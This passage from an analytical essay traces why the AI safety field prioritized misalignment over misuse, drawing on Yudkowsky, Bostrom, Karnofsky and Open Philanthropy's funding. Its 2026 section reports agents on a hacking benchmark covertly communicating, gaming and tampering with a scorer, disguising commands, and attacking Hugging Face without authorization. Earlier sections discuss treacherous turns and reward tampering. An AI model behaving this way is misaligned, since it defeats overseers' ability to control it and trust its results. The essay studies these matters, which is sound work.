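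Still, these readers saw plenty of disagreement. In September 2008, Yudkowsky described his change of mind in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, and Shane Legg, who would co-found the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments. Legg thought that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things, and he expected someone else to build a powerful AI before Yudkowsky's group was ready. Yudkowsky answered that friendliness was not a separate module that one could add to a finished design. Toward the end of the year, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for weeks on Hanson's blog about whether AI would make a sudden jump, and MIRI later turned the debate into a book.

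Hanson disputed how fast AI would improve, Legg disputed how to make it safe, and neither argument was mainly about misuse. A reader who followed both would have learned to question the founders' forecasts and methods, but would have had little practice asking whether people with bad intentions were the bigger problem.

### *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) took the argument to a much larger audience, including a major future funder. Campos and Schiff say it drew largely on ideas from people at MIRI and FHI. A 2014 summary from IEET, a think tank on the ethics of technology, sets out the book's three kinds of "malignant" failure. In perverse instantiation, the AI achieves its goal in a way its programmers would hate. In infrastructure profusion, it converts everything within reach into equipment for pursuing the goal. In mind crime, it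 mistreats conscious minds it has created inside itself. In all three, the system acts against its makers' wishes. The failures people remember and retell are mostly about a single machine, although the book also has a chapter on worlds with many competing AIs and discusses races between rival projects.

One example shows how earlier texts influenced later ones. In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky imagined an AI trained to value smiling human faces, which then fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiley faces. In *Superintelligence*, an AI with the goal of making people smile paralyzes their facial muscles into permanent grins. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 agenda by Dario Amodei and colleagues, describes a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess, and so might switch off its own vision. The lesson is nearly the same in all three, that an AI can meet its goal in a way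 its designers didn't intend, but the 2016 example is set in an office, and researchers could test the problem on software they already had.

In January 2015, after the book and before the agenda, a new nonprofit called the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought people from the founding organizations together with mainstream AI researchers. The research priorities that accompanied the resulting open letter included unemployment, autonomous weapons, privacy and defenses against hackers, as well as the control of very capable systems. So the field could have developed around a wider set of threats at that point, with respected computer scientists already involved.

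*Concrete Problems* was narrower. It proposed five problems: avoiding harmful side effects, preventing a system from gaming its reward, supervising work that is impractical to check in full, exploring safely, and coping with situations unlike those in training. All five concern accidents. The paper listed misuse, along with privacy, fairness and security, among related problems that it left to others. It acknowledged the work of MIRI and FHI but said that this work had not focused much on modern machine learning.

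The agenda was partly a translation of the founders' worries into engineering terms. Amodei had joined a phone conversation about the Singularity Institute's work as early as 2011. But researchers who had never heard of Yudkowsky were already studying safe exploration and changes between training and use. Engineers have also long treated safety, which concerns accidents, separately from security, which concerns attackers, and that habit alone could have produced an agenda limited to accidents.

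The 2010 warning about AIs that feign benevolence is a clearer example of an inherited concern. Researchers now study this problem in models trained to deceive, and few engineers would have thought of it by looking at the ordinary failures of cleaning robots.

### The threat outlived the method

The founders' way of working on the problem did not last nearly as well. The 2010 statement expressed hope for strong guarantees about what an AI is trying to do, even as it made a million changes to its own code. From 2013, MIRI pursued the mathematics behind such guarantees. Its researchers studied, for example, how an agent could trust a successor smarter than itself, and how to assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. It ran workshops and paid for groups around the world to run their own. In 2017 it added a program that relied more on engineering. In 2020 Nate Soares, then its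 director, wrote that this program had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI now puts public outreach and governance first.

Most technical researchers outside MIRI now run experiments on trained models, but they still use the founders' vocabulary. Campos and Schiff mention "agents", "alignment" and "corrigibility" (an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down). MIRI does not regard these researchers as continuing its work, and its 2024 update describes the field as "mostly working on topics orthogonal to the core difficulties". The founders and their successors have rejected each other's methods, but both still treat misaligned AI as the central threat.

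Newcomers evidently judged some things for themselves, since the mathematics didn't survive. They may not have judged the threat in the same way, because methods get much better feedback. A researcher can discover within a year or two that a theorem doesn't help explain a neural network, but nobody can run an experiment to find out whether misaligned AI is more likely than a human dictator to ruin the future. In Mayr's biology, the founders' traits last longest when they don't affect survival, and a field's choice of threat may last for a similar reason.

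The weaker the case for misalignment was, the more strongly its survival as a central threat supports a founder effect. Suppose that, under a founder effect, misalignment had a 95 percent chance of still being central after twenty years. If newcomers judged independently, the chance would equal the probability that a careful person ranked misalignment first. If that probability was 50 percent, misalignment's survival favors a founder effect by almost two to one. If it was 90 percent, the ratio is only 1.06 to one, which is almost no evidence. The decline of the mathematics doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, since a method that yields little would probably have lost followers either way.

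The parts of the threat that newcomers dropped are more informative. The 2020 survey suggests that many in the field had moved away from the single powerful agent and the sudden jump in capability, and kept only the concern about mistaken goals, which looks like independent judgment. But the jump was also why Yudkowsky thought that interactions among many systems would hardly matter, so researchers who gave it up should have reconsidered structural risk, unless they had found a new reason to leave it in the background. If most simply carried on with misalignment, they kept the founders' conclusion after giving up one of the reasons for it, which is much closer to a founder effect.

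### Founders who were already convinced

The comparison with genetics has a serious weakness. Mayr's migrants are a random sample of their population, and their genes have nothing to do with why they left. The founders of AI safety started organizations because an argument had convinced them, so their concern may be a result of the argument rather than an accident. If Yudkowsky had taken up chemistry instead, someone else convinced by the argument might have founded much the same institute a few years later.

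Yudkowsky's history supports this objection. He started an institute to build AI and gave up that plan when he concluded that his reasoning was wrong. If the institute had merely preserved its founder's original enthusiasm, it would have kept trying to build AI as fast as possible. There is also some sign that others could reach similar conclusions on their own. MIRI's 2013 blog post singled out the legal scholar Richard Posner, whose 2004 book discussed the dangers of general AI, as apparently independent of the Bostrom-Yudkowsky tradition but still largely consistent with its basic points.

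The objection seems right about why the founders were worried, but that doesn't make their agreement good evidence for the worry. Bostrom (2009) conceded in *The Future of Humanity* that people who think the threats are severe are presumably more likely to write books about them. Suppose a thousand people hear an argument, fifty find it convincing, and a new institute hires all its staff from those fifty. Everyone at the institute agrees with the argument, although 95 percent of the people who heard it do not. If the institute then recruits through essays that make the same argument, it will keep attracting people who agree. The number of people thinking independently may also be small. One reader of MIRI's 2024 update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared similar assumptions.

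Self-selection also doesn't explain why this particular argument got an institute. In April 2000, three months before Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published a widely read essay in Wired. Joy feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would let individuals and small groups cause mass destruction, and he called for limits on dangerous research. In its 2010 statement, the Singularity Institute mentioned his proposal and objected that a global treaty would be hard to enforce. Joy's essay had far more readers at the time than anything Yudkowsky had written, but no lasting research institute grew out of it. If Joy had hired a staff and spent the next nine years recruiting through a blog, the people who later looked for a field concerned with dangerous technology might have found one centered on misuse.

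## Whether misalignment was chosen on its merits

The founders of AI safety were already convinced when they started their organizations, but Open Philanthropy could have spent its money on almost any cause when it took up the subject in 2015. It also published its reasons early. If anyone picked misalignment after comparing it with other threats, the comparison should appear in what Open Philanthropy's staff wrote between 2015 and 2017.

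### The case for a deliberate choice

In 2016, a donor who wanted to prevent the worst effects of advanced AI could have settled on misalignment without having any ties to Yudkowsky or Bostrom or having read the early blogs. Terrorists and would-be dictators already had opponents, such as police forces, courts and rival states, but hardly anyone had the job of making sure that a future system smarter than people would do what they wanted. AI companies would fix failures that annoyed their customers, but they earned little by preparing for the failures of systems that might be decades away. Part of the problem was technical, so a few dozen researchers might make progress without having to persuade a government. A late start could also be fatal, because a powerful enough system with the wrong goals would keep people from correcting it. People have overthrown dictators, though AI might make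 future ones much harder to remove.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy in its early years, later discussed six issues in *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, including misalignment, power imbalances between countries, the legal status of digital minds and the speed of AI development. He remarked that the other five seem irrelevant if misaligned AI defeats humanity. He thought it enormously important which country or coalition leads the way on AI, but feared that people generally overrate this concern compared with misalignment. In his view, they get more excited about helping the good guys win than about avoiding a disaster that would hit everyone, and they are too confident about who the good guys are.

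This is the kind of direct comparison that the merit account needs. But Karnofsky wrote it years after Open Philanthropy began funding work on misalignment, so it is better evidence of why he stayed with the priority than of why he adopted it. The argument about order also applies to other threats. If a small group used obedient AI to take permanent control, nobody else would have much say over the remaining issues either. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* (2024) covers catastrophes that people could still cause after someone solves alignment, by building AI-enabled weapons or deploying AI recklessly. Which threat deserves attention first therefore depends on how likely each one is and how soon it could happen, and the argument about order can't establish either.

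### What Open Philanthropy wrote in 2015 and 2016

Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is a short report from 2015, before the main commitment. It describes how an agent with a seemingly harmless goal might seize resources that people need. It also describes governments using AI for surveillance, terrorists using it for cyberattacks, and countries expecting a rival to gain a military advantage, which could unsettle nuclear deterrence. The report notes that MIRI and FHI had not focused much on these uses of AI and that they had been analyzed less, but it calls such risks "potentially as important" as losing control of an AI.

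This judgment came from a conversation with Dario Amodei, then one of Open Philanthropy's scientific advisers. He suggested that the military and geopolitical effects of AI might be among its most serious, least studied and hardest to address risks. A year later Amodei and his co-authors published *Concrete Problems*, which covered accidents and left misuse to others. So at least one influential researcher worked on accidents even though he didn't think misuse was minor, possibly because misuse seemed hard to address.

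In May 2016, Karnofsky announced in a blog post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy that year. He had taken several years to change his mind, and he argued for the decision under the three criteria that it used for all its causes.

Under importance, he estimated at least a 10 percent chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He then discussed misuse before accidents. He thought AI might speed up the invention of an enormously powerful technology, which could do "nearly limitless" damage in the hands of authoritarians or terrorists. Still, he didn't want misuse to dominate people's thinking about AI any more than it does for other powerful technologies.

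Karnofsky was less sure about accidents. He thought a capable system might pursue a badly specified goal and could cause a global catastrophe. Its makers might not catch the problem in testing, because it might appear only in complicated real situations. But his rough impression was that such an accident was not very likely overall, since he expected people to take precautions. He had found very large differences of opinion about this and thought he might change his mind within a year.

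He ranked economic disruption lower for three reasons. Job losses would probably build up gradually, giving society time to respond. The damage would be less extreme and, in particular, less likely to amount to a global catastrophe. Other people were also already paying somewhat more attention to it. He said Open Philanthropy could easily change this judgment as it learned more.

On neglectedness, Karnofsky counted only a few organizations working to reduce the risks, most of them connected to effective altruism. Their staff had little contact with mainstream AI research. Elon Musk had funded a grant program but was now putting his time into OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size. He wanted more technical research and more institutions that could work out how governments and companies should respond to AI. He was also "particularly interested" in ways to reduce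 future misuse.

Tractability had long been his biggest doubt, because preparing for a technology so far off might be futile. He had since come to think that researchers could already do useful technical work on accidents. One of his examples was an AI that learns by maximizing a reward signal, as DeepMind's Atari player did with its game score. A more capable version with access to the real world might tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, then resist anyone who tried to repair it. It might also look safe in every test, because it would not find this strategy until it was sophisticated enough. Researchers could already start looking for designs without this flaw.

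He was more cautious about misuse. He thought regulating AI in 2016 would probably do more harm than good, for example by driving research underground or abroad. He also thought that people Open Philanthropy paid to think and talk about misuse would have a reason to attract as much attention as possible, which might bring on premature regulation. He still said he was open to funding careful policy analysis.

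### Which threats were really compared?

Open Philanthropy compared AI with its other causes. Karnofsky wrote that the stakes in AI were far higher than in anything it had explored in US policy, even after discounting for the 90 percent chance that transformative AI would not arrive within 20 years. He also compared economic disruption with the other threats from AI, ranked it lower, and gave his reasons.

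Karnofsky compared misuse and accidents in much less depth. He did not rank them or give a probability for either. Nothing he wrote about importance puts accidents ahead, and his colleagues had judged a year earlier that misuse had received less analysis. Accidents had a clear advantage only in tractability.

A large enough advantage in tractability can justify the choice. Suppose that misuse was twice as likely as an accident to cause a catastrophe, and that half as many people were working on it. As before, let the value of one more person be likelihood times tractability, divided by the number of people already at work. If both threats were equally tractable, one more person would do four times as much good on misuse, so accidents would have to be more than four times as tractable to be the better choice. Someone could have believed they were in 2016, when there was a list of technical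 problems to work on for accidents and no similar list for misuse. If a donor also counted government counterterrorism staff as people working on misuse, accidents would need a smaller advantage in tractability, or none.

Karnofsky also thought that if technical work found promising ways to make accidents much less likely, people could usefully turn their attention to misuse, and that if accidents proved hard to prevent, the technical work would be even more valuable. This is good evidence that the prioritization was deliberate, since he said in advance what might change the plan. But both outcomes depend on accidents, and he did not describe a discovery about misuse that would have led him to put misuse first.

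Karnofsky worried about an "echo chamber" problem, in which his closest advisers and the effective altruism community had reinforced his views. To test this, his team asked to talk with 35 AI researchers it didn't already know well, including likely critics, and got 25 conversations. About three-quarters were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private labs. The team met fewer strong skeptics than it had expected, although a few high-profile researchers who might have been skeptical declined to talk. Most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive, but most had not spent much time on the subject. Their support suggests that the cause was not absurd, but it is weak evidence that they would have put accidents ahead of misuse, or that they had compared the two.

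A talk from the following year shows that Open Philanthropy knew about the imbalance. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Daniel Dewey (2017), who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, distinguished misalignment from "strategic risks", which come from how governments, companies and other powerful actors respond to AI. These include arms races and the misuse of AI by a government or company that gains a strong lead. Dewey began with strategic risks because they had "historically been less emphasized" among effective altruists.

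Dewey then said that Open Philanthropy was not sure how to build a field to study strategic risks. The work needed people who understood geopolitics, technology policy and machine learning, and no academic discipline already had such people. Misalignment was easier because university AI departments already had professors and students with suitable skills. Dewey also reviewed the 2016 case for prioritizing AI after its first year, and found that transformative AI within 20 years still looked plausible, few other funders had arrived, and AI researchers had been easier to interest than expected. These were reasons to keep AI as a priority, but he didn't say whether the balance between misalignment and strategic risks should change.

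Dewey's explanation supports the merit account, since he knew about the neglected alternative and gave a practical reason for doing less about it. But his reason concerns where a funder can find researchers, not which danger is greater.

### The arguments changed and the priority stayed

The most serious objection to the merit account is that, within a few years, many people in the field had stopped relying on the argument that made misalignment famous, yet misalignment was still the field's main concern.

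Adamczewski (2019) traced the change in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*. He wrote that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* focused on alignment, assumed that AI would probably improve in a sudden jump, and concluded that an existential catastrophe was likely. Several steps in the argument depended on the jump. It would give one AI system an overwhelming lead over its rivals and leave people no time to solve alignment by trial and error. It would also make a "treacherous turn" likely, in which an AI behaves well while weak and turns on its makers once strong. If AI improves gradually, weaker systems should try to deceive people and fail, which would alert people to the danger.

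Paul Christiano and Katja Grace dropped the assumption of a sudden jump in AI capabilities but kept misalignment. They argued that if AI spread through the economy before anyone had solved alignment, human values would gradually lose their influence over the future. Adamczewski thought they left open whether this would be an existential catastrophe. Others dropped misalignment too, and worried instead about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that would wear away human values. Adamczewski considered these risks rarely existential in scale. He also found that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's, and that it wasn't always clear which argument motivated someone in the field.

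Richard Ngo noticed the same variety at a conference on AI safety in January 2019. His *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* lists six arguments that someone could accept or reject separately. Three are about misalignment. An AI might single-mindedly maximize the wrong thing, its training might give it goals that nobody chose, or AIs might come to run the economy and make decisions too complex for people to check. The other three are that no human can be trusted with absolute power, that people may misuse AI or leave it open to hackers, and that anything with such large effects deserves study.

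Although more arguments usually make a conclusion more likely, Ngo wrote that if a field's conclusions stay the same while its reasons change, "that's a warning sign for motivated cognition". People may have wanted to keep the conclusion and looked for new reasons to hold it.

He also offered a defense, which he credited to the researcher Beth Barnes. Before anyone had built a nuclear weapon, people could have worried that someone would use one deliberately, that one would go off by accident, that the chain reaction would be larger than expected, or that such weapons would destabilize politics. Campaigners in the 1930s might have disagreed about all of these dangers and still been right to worry.

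The analogy is a good defense of worrying about AI, but it gives less support for ranking misalignment above the other threats. A government that feared deliberate use of nuclear weapons would have wanted treaties, while one that feared accidents would have wanted better locks and switches. Campaigners who switched from one fear to the other should have changed what they worked on, even if nuclear weapons remained their cause. Similarly, someone could give up all three misalignment arguments on Ngo's list, accept the one about misuse, and still honestly say that AI safety is a priority.

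In the discussion that followed, Ngo suggested several ways the arguments could have changed. The people who first made them might have changed their minds, or only their emphasis. Or the original arguments might have drawn new people into the field, who then rejected those arguments and came up with others. This last possibility is very close to a founder effect. Someone joins the field because of an argument and later finds it weak, but by then she has colleagues, skills and a job there. Some recruits would leave at that point, and those who stayed would have found another reason to stay.

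Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI, took the criticism furthest. He had made the case for "measured skepticism" at an effective altruism conference in London in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (Garfinkel, 2018). In an online question session, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* (Garfinkel, 2020), he said he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, though he still considered AI safety and governance high priorities. He remembered a strong feeling among longtermists a few years earlier that AI was by far the most urgent problem. People wondered whether a doctorate in machine learning made sense, since powerful AI might arrive before the student graduated. Average views had since become calmer and more varied.

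Garfinkel argued that new evidence could not fully explain this. A 2018 essay by Christiano against a sudden jump had influenced many people, but Garfinkel saw no clear reason why someone couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s. Machine learning had also largely replaced older approaches to AI by the time *Superintelligence* appeared. So either the community had been slow to examine its main argument, or it was now wrong to drop it. "I feel that something went wrong, epistemically," he wrote, although he wasn't sure what. He suspected that people deferred too much and underestimated how uncertain the field's prominent members were.

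### Changes of emphasis and early critics

Some people who had been in the field longer thought that its emphasis had shifted and that the critics had mistaken this for a change of mind. One early participant told Ngo that many of the supposedly new arguments had come up years before, but nobody had written them down clearly. He and others had wanted a single AI in charge partly because they expected a rapid jump, but also because they thought a world of many competing AIs might end badly.

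A colleague of Garfinkel's remembered the period differently too. As far as he could tell, the main positions of 2020 were already recognizable in mid-2016, and by the summer of 2017 people at key organizations were saying that something else had replaced the Bostrom-Yudkowsky model. He knew few people who had changed their minds in a major way, and thought instead that younger researchers had joined who agreed more with Christiano than with MIRI. He attributed their views mostly to their background in machine learning, but Rohin Shah, one of the researchers he had named, pointed out that he, Christiano and another researcher had all come from other areas of computer science. Shah suspected that they had chosen machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach.

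Shah's correction supports the merit account on methods, since these researchers moved to a new technical area because they disagreed with the founders. But they continued to work on misalignment. The colleague also had a story that fits the founder effect better. Around 2016, he saw people puzzle over brief, cryptic remarks that had reached them third-hand from a supposed authority. At one point, people around him were worried that "people at OpenAI" expected powerful AI soon, although nobody was clear about who these people were or how soon they meant.

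Another reply is that the field had always had critics. Garfinkel agreed that Hanson and Grace had written good critiques more than a decade earlier, and a longtime contributor to LessWrong pointed to objections he had posted there. This answers the charge that the community suppressed disagreement, but it makes the timing harder to explain, because the objections were available for years before they had much effect. When they did, many researchers came to think the scenario in *Superintelligence* less likely (69 percent of respondents to the 2020 survey said they had), but the field kept giving most of its attention to misalignment.

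The objection has less force against Open Philanthropy's decision, because Karnofsky's case didn't depend on a jump. He wrote that rapid and unexpected progress "could" make all the risks worse, but that it would not necessarily happen. In a 2015 report, Open Philanthropy's staff recommended *Superintelligence* as the most detailed argument for one particular risk, but said they did not endorse all of it. Someone who accepted the 2016 case and later came to expect gradual progress would have had no strong reason to withdraw the money.

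A decision can also be right even if the reasoning behind it was poor, as Garfinkel himself pointed out. So few people worked on AI safety and governance in 2017 that he doubted effective altruists had put much more than the ideal amount of work into it. He put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at between 0.1 and 1 percent, which he knew was low for the field, but he thought even this was more than enough to justify a lot of work. His estimate covers AI as a whole, though, so it supports focusing on misalignment only if misalignment makes up most of the risk.

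### How much the priority's survival proves

Suppose an observer in 2019 thinks it equally likely that the field prioritizes misalignment for good reasons or out of inertia. The main argument for the priority then loses most of its support. The priority might survive this 40 percent of the time if people hold it for good reasons, since secondary arguments are sometimes enough, and 90 percent of the time if it rests on habit, jobs and friendships. When the observer sees that it has survived, the probability of inertia rises from 50 percent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.4), or 69 percent.

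Now suppose someone supplies a good new argument soon after the old one fails. A reasoned priority might then survive 80 percent of the time. With the same starting odds, the probability of inertia is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or 53 percent, so the observer has learned almost nothing from the priority's survival. The numbers are invented, but they show that the conclusion depends mainly on how good the replacement arguments were.

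The best candidate for a replacement was the 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* by Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith concentrated on whether AI systems would seek power, and put less weight than some earlier writers on a very rapid escalation in AI's abilities, on AI that improves itself, and on one actor coming to dominate the world. The report filled much of the gap that Adamczewski had complained about, because it gave a detailed case for misalignment without a sudden jump in AI's abilities. However, it came about two years after his complaint, and the priority had survived in the meantime on sketchier arguments. I would therefore put the relevant figure between 40 and 80 percent, which leaves inertia only moderately favored.

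People committed to a conclusion look hard for new arguments for it, so a field that kept its focus out of inertia would probably produce some too. The existence of Carlsmith's argument therefore doesn't by itself favor the merit account. The test is whether the argument would persuade a careful person with no stake in the answer. Garfinkel is close to being such a person, since he rejected the classic argument and still thought AI deserved high priority. But he had built a career in the field, and people who rejected the arguments and found other work are much less likely to have taken part in the discussion.

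The observer also has to decide what counts as survival. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen's 2025 statement of Open Philanthropy's aims, lists three dangers side by side: extreme misuse (including authoritarian control), loss of control over AI agents, and rapid change that leads to global security threats. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that the focus on the highest-stakes risks had not changed since the early days. A priority this broad can survive almost any change in the arguments, because it covers whichever threat looks worst. Its survival is therefore no evidence about misalignment in particular.

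### Misaligned agents in 2026

For most of this history, nobody could point to a serious case of an AI system working against its operators' wishes. But by mid-2026, the evaluation group METR had enough incidents to chart them in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026). It rated each one by how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended and by what the agent did to avoid detection.

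A much larger incident followed in July. OpenAI was testing its agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent must break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

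Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the hidden codes without doing the tasks. They wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating, so they organized projects to fool or tamper with it. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to learn how the scorer worked, even though they recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. In about 7 percent of the records the investigators examined, an agent had run one command and made it look like another.

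The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, looked almost entirely at one week of activity, and relied on often unreliable AI agents to read the enormous records. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) added that the agents under investigation only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the scorer. Ajeya Cotra, writing only for herself in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident far more severe than any other misalignment incident on the public record. She judged it more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Her assessment is a personal impression from someone in the safety field and deserves less weight than the counts of agents and messages.

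Even so, the incident makes the concern about misalignment considerably stronger. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face. They did it in pursuit of a high score, without their operators' authorization. The incident supports the gradual version of the concern better than the one in *Superintelligence*, because it involved many agents and people caught them long before they could take over anything. In 2020 Garfinkel expected that if training tended to produce deceptive systems, people would first see failed or relatively harmless attempts.

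The incident is a reason to worry about misuse as well as misalignment, because a criminal could use agents with the same hacking skills. It therefore does not establish that misalignment deserves more attention than misuse.

Events in 2026 also cannot explain a choice that Yudkowsky made in the early 2000s or Karnofsky made in 2016. People can adopt a priority because someone they trust held it, and still turn out to be right. To learn why people adopted this one, we need to know what they had read, whom they trusted and which alternatives they considered at the time. The incident suggests at most that a careful person could have found something convincing in the founders' argument, which makes it slightly more plausible that people chose the priority on its merits.

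The new evidence also makes inertia harder to detect from now on, because it gives people who chose misalignment on its merits a good reason to keep working on it. If most of the field is still working on misalignment in 2030, observers will be able to infer very little from that about whether inertia kept it there.

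## How a few donors shaped the field

Open Philanthropy's 2016 case for working on AI gives reasons but doesn't explain how Karnofsky came to accept them. He described this later the same year in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. His change of mind matters because he had so much influence. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) explained that Open Philanthropy deliberately gave major weight to the views of individual leaders, and he called his own change from skeptic to advocate a major factor in its decision to take up AI.

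### Karnofsky changes his mind

In 2007, the year he co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, Karnofsky met several people close to MIRI, including Carl Shulman, who introduced him to Yudkowsky's argument about AI with the wrong goals. Karnofsky enjoyed the topic and accepted the basic logic, but he felt unqualified to judge whether MIRI was right, so he looked at who else believed it and found hardly anyone with relevant expertise. He inferred that experts must have strong objections, even if he did not know what they were. MIRI's staff also seemed to think they might build general AI themselves, well before anyone else, which added to his doubts.

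Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell began to think harder about MIRI in 2011. He was not entirely sure why, but he suspected it was partly because GiveWell was looking for ways to judge unproven ideas, and partly because people in MIRI's circle had taken an interest in GiveWell, so he was getting more questions about donating to MIRI. In 2012 he published a long critique. He argued that future AI might work as a "tool", which gives people information and leaves them to act on it, while MIRI seemed to assume "agents", which act for themselves. None of the MIRI supporters he talked to had a good explanation of why agents were likely, and friends in technical fields often found the tool idea natural. His critique therefore rested partly on argument and partly on a guess that experts who had not spoken up had much the same objection in mind.

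He began to doubt the guess after he moved to San Francisco in 2013. New acquaintances who worked on machine learning gave him the impression that most of their colleagues either had no interest in MIRI's topics or feared looking unserious if they discussed them, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk. This was secondhand evidence of what experts thought. In January 2014 his team started a short investigation of AI risk, and by June he suspected that people were neglecting something they could usefully work on.

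Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it came out that year. He thought it made much the same case as MIRI, but more clearly and carefully, and he would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem". Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he saw no AI researcher raise his tool objection. After the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, he concluded that the strong hidden counterarguments did not exist. The argument he now accepted was close to the one he had heard in 2007, and the evidence from the book's reception and the conference was again mostly about other people's opinions.

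Technical evidence, which depended much less on whom he knew, also gave him a more direct reason to drop his objection. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. He had also expected that people would be able to see how a system reached its answers, but deep learning made this very hard.

By 2016 Karnofsky had also resolved to put more weight on arguments "getting significant attention from the relevant people in the effective altruism community". His reasons went beyond AI, since farm animal welfare and biosecurity, two other causes popular in the community, had done well when Open Philanthropy assessed them. But Open Philanthropy and the community shared the goal of doing as much good as possible and, to a large extent, the same way of choosing causes, so some of their agreement was to be expected. He acknowledged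 that nobody yet knew whether the work on AI would turn out well.

He had also decided that no academic field contained the relevant experts, and that nobody had clearly thought more about the issues than Bostrom or MIRI's staff. A funder who believes this has good reason to consult the field's founders, but few other people to ask whether their answers are right.

### What the early acquaintance changed

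*Superintelligence*, the Puerto Rico conference and the rise of deep learning would all have happened even if Karnofsky had never met anyone from MIRI. A foundation looking for global catastrophic risks in 2015 would probably have come across AI in the news. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute that January, so the field could get money in other ways.

The questions in 2011, the critique in 2012 and probably the early start of the investigation in 2014 did depend on Karnofsky's early meetings. The meetings also made the book's reception matter more to him, because it refuted a prediction he had made. A newcomer might have taken the praise for a passing fashion. Without the meetings, he would probably still have come to fund work on AI, perhaps a year or two later.

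The acquaintance may have had more effect on which threat he studied. For eight years, he was considering whether MIRI was right about alignment. In his account of those years, he almost never considers whether misuse or power concentration might be worse, although he discussed misuse in the public case of 2016. He tested MIRI's claim very thoroughly before he accepted it, which is good evidence that he judged it independently but poor evidence that he had compared it with the alternatives.

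Still, Karnofsky probably did not simply copy his acquaintances, since he resisted them for seven years and published a long critique during that time. He considered his changing social circle a "relatively minor" factor, though people are not good at judging how much their friends influence them. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI, but he described his other housemates as only loosely tied to effective altruism and said he saw little of the community socially. By March 2017 the ties were closer. In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), its write-up of a large grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky was already convinced by early 2015, so these ties probably help explain later grants more than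 the original decision.

### The first grants

Even before Open Philanthropy, the field depended on a few rich people. Campos and Schiff name the investor Peter Thiel as MIRI's lead donor. Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, and Thiel became the company's first investor.

The 2026 dataset of the field's history puts Open Philanthropy's annual grants for technical safety at $1.19 million in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016, $43.2 million in 2017 and a peak of $81.7 million in 2021. The 2015 total was a single grant of $1,186,000, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). A $30 million grant to OpenAI accounts for 82 percent of the rise between 2016 and 2017, and without it the 2017 total would have been $13.2 million. Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) says the grant was for three years at $10 million a year. Counting only the first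 payment lowers the 2017 total to $23.2 million. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. The 2021 peak also includes multiyear grants, such as $11 million over five years for Russell's research center at Berkeley.

The early growth came from a handful of decisions, not all of which favored misalignment. The 2015 grant added money to a competition that Musk had funded with $6 million. Nearly 300 teams applied, and the 37 winners included projects on learning human preferences and keeping superintelligent systems aligned, but also on autonomous weapons and the economic effects of AI. Open Philanthropy welcomed the variety because it thought nobody could yet know which research would matter.

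A narrower group ran the competition and judged the entries. Amodei helped Open Philanthropy review the first round of applications. Dewey, who had worked with Beckstead, did much to administer the competition while he was still at FHI. Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's former executive director, had already joined Open Philanthropy as an analyst. Open Philanthropy disclosed these connections when it announced the grant. The founders' colleagues had begun to advise the field's main donor, and some now worked for it, though this does not show that anyone chose badly.

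Open Philanthropy gave money to OpenAI mainly to gain influence. Karnofsky would join the board, help oversee safety and governance, and press for alignment research and careful study of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy thought that if transformative AI came early, OpenAI was fairly likely to have far more influence than groups that only studied the risks. Some people in the field later objected that the grant had sped up AI development. Others replied, in Campos and Schiff's account, that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some say in OpenAI's approach to safety.

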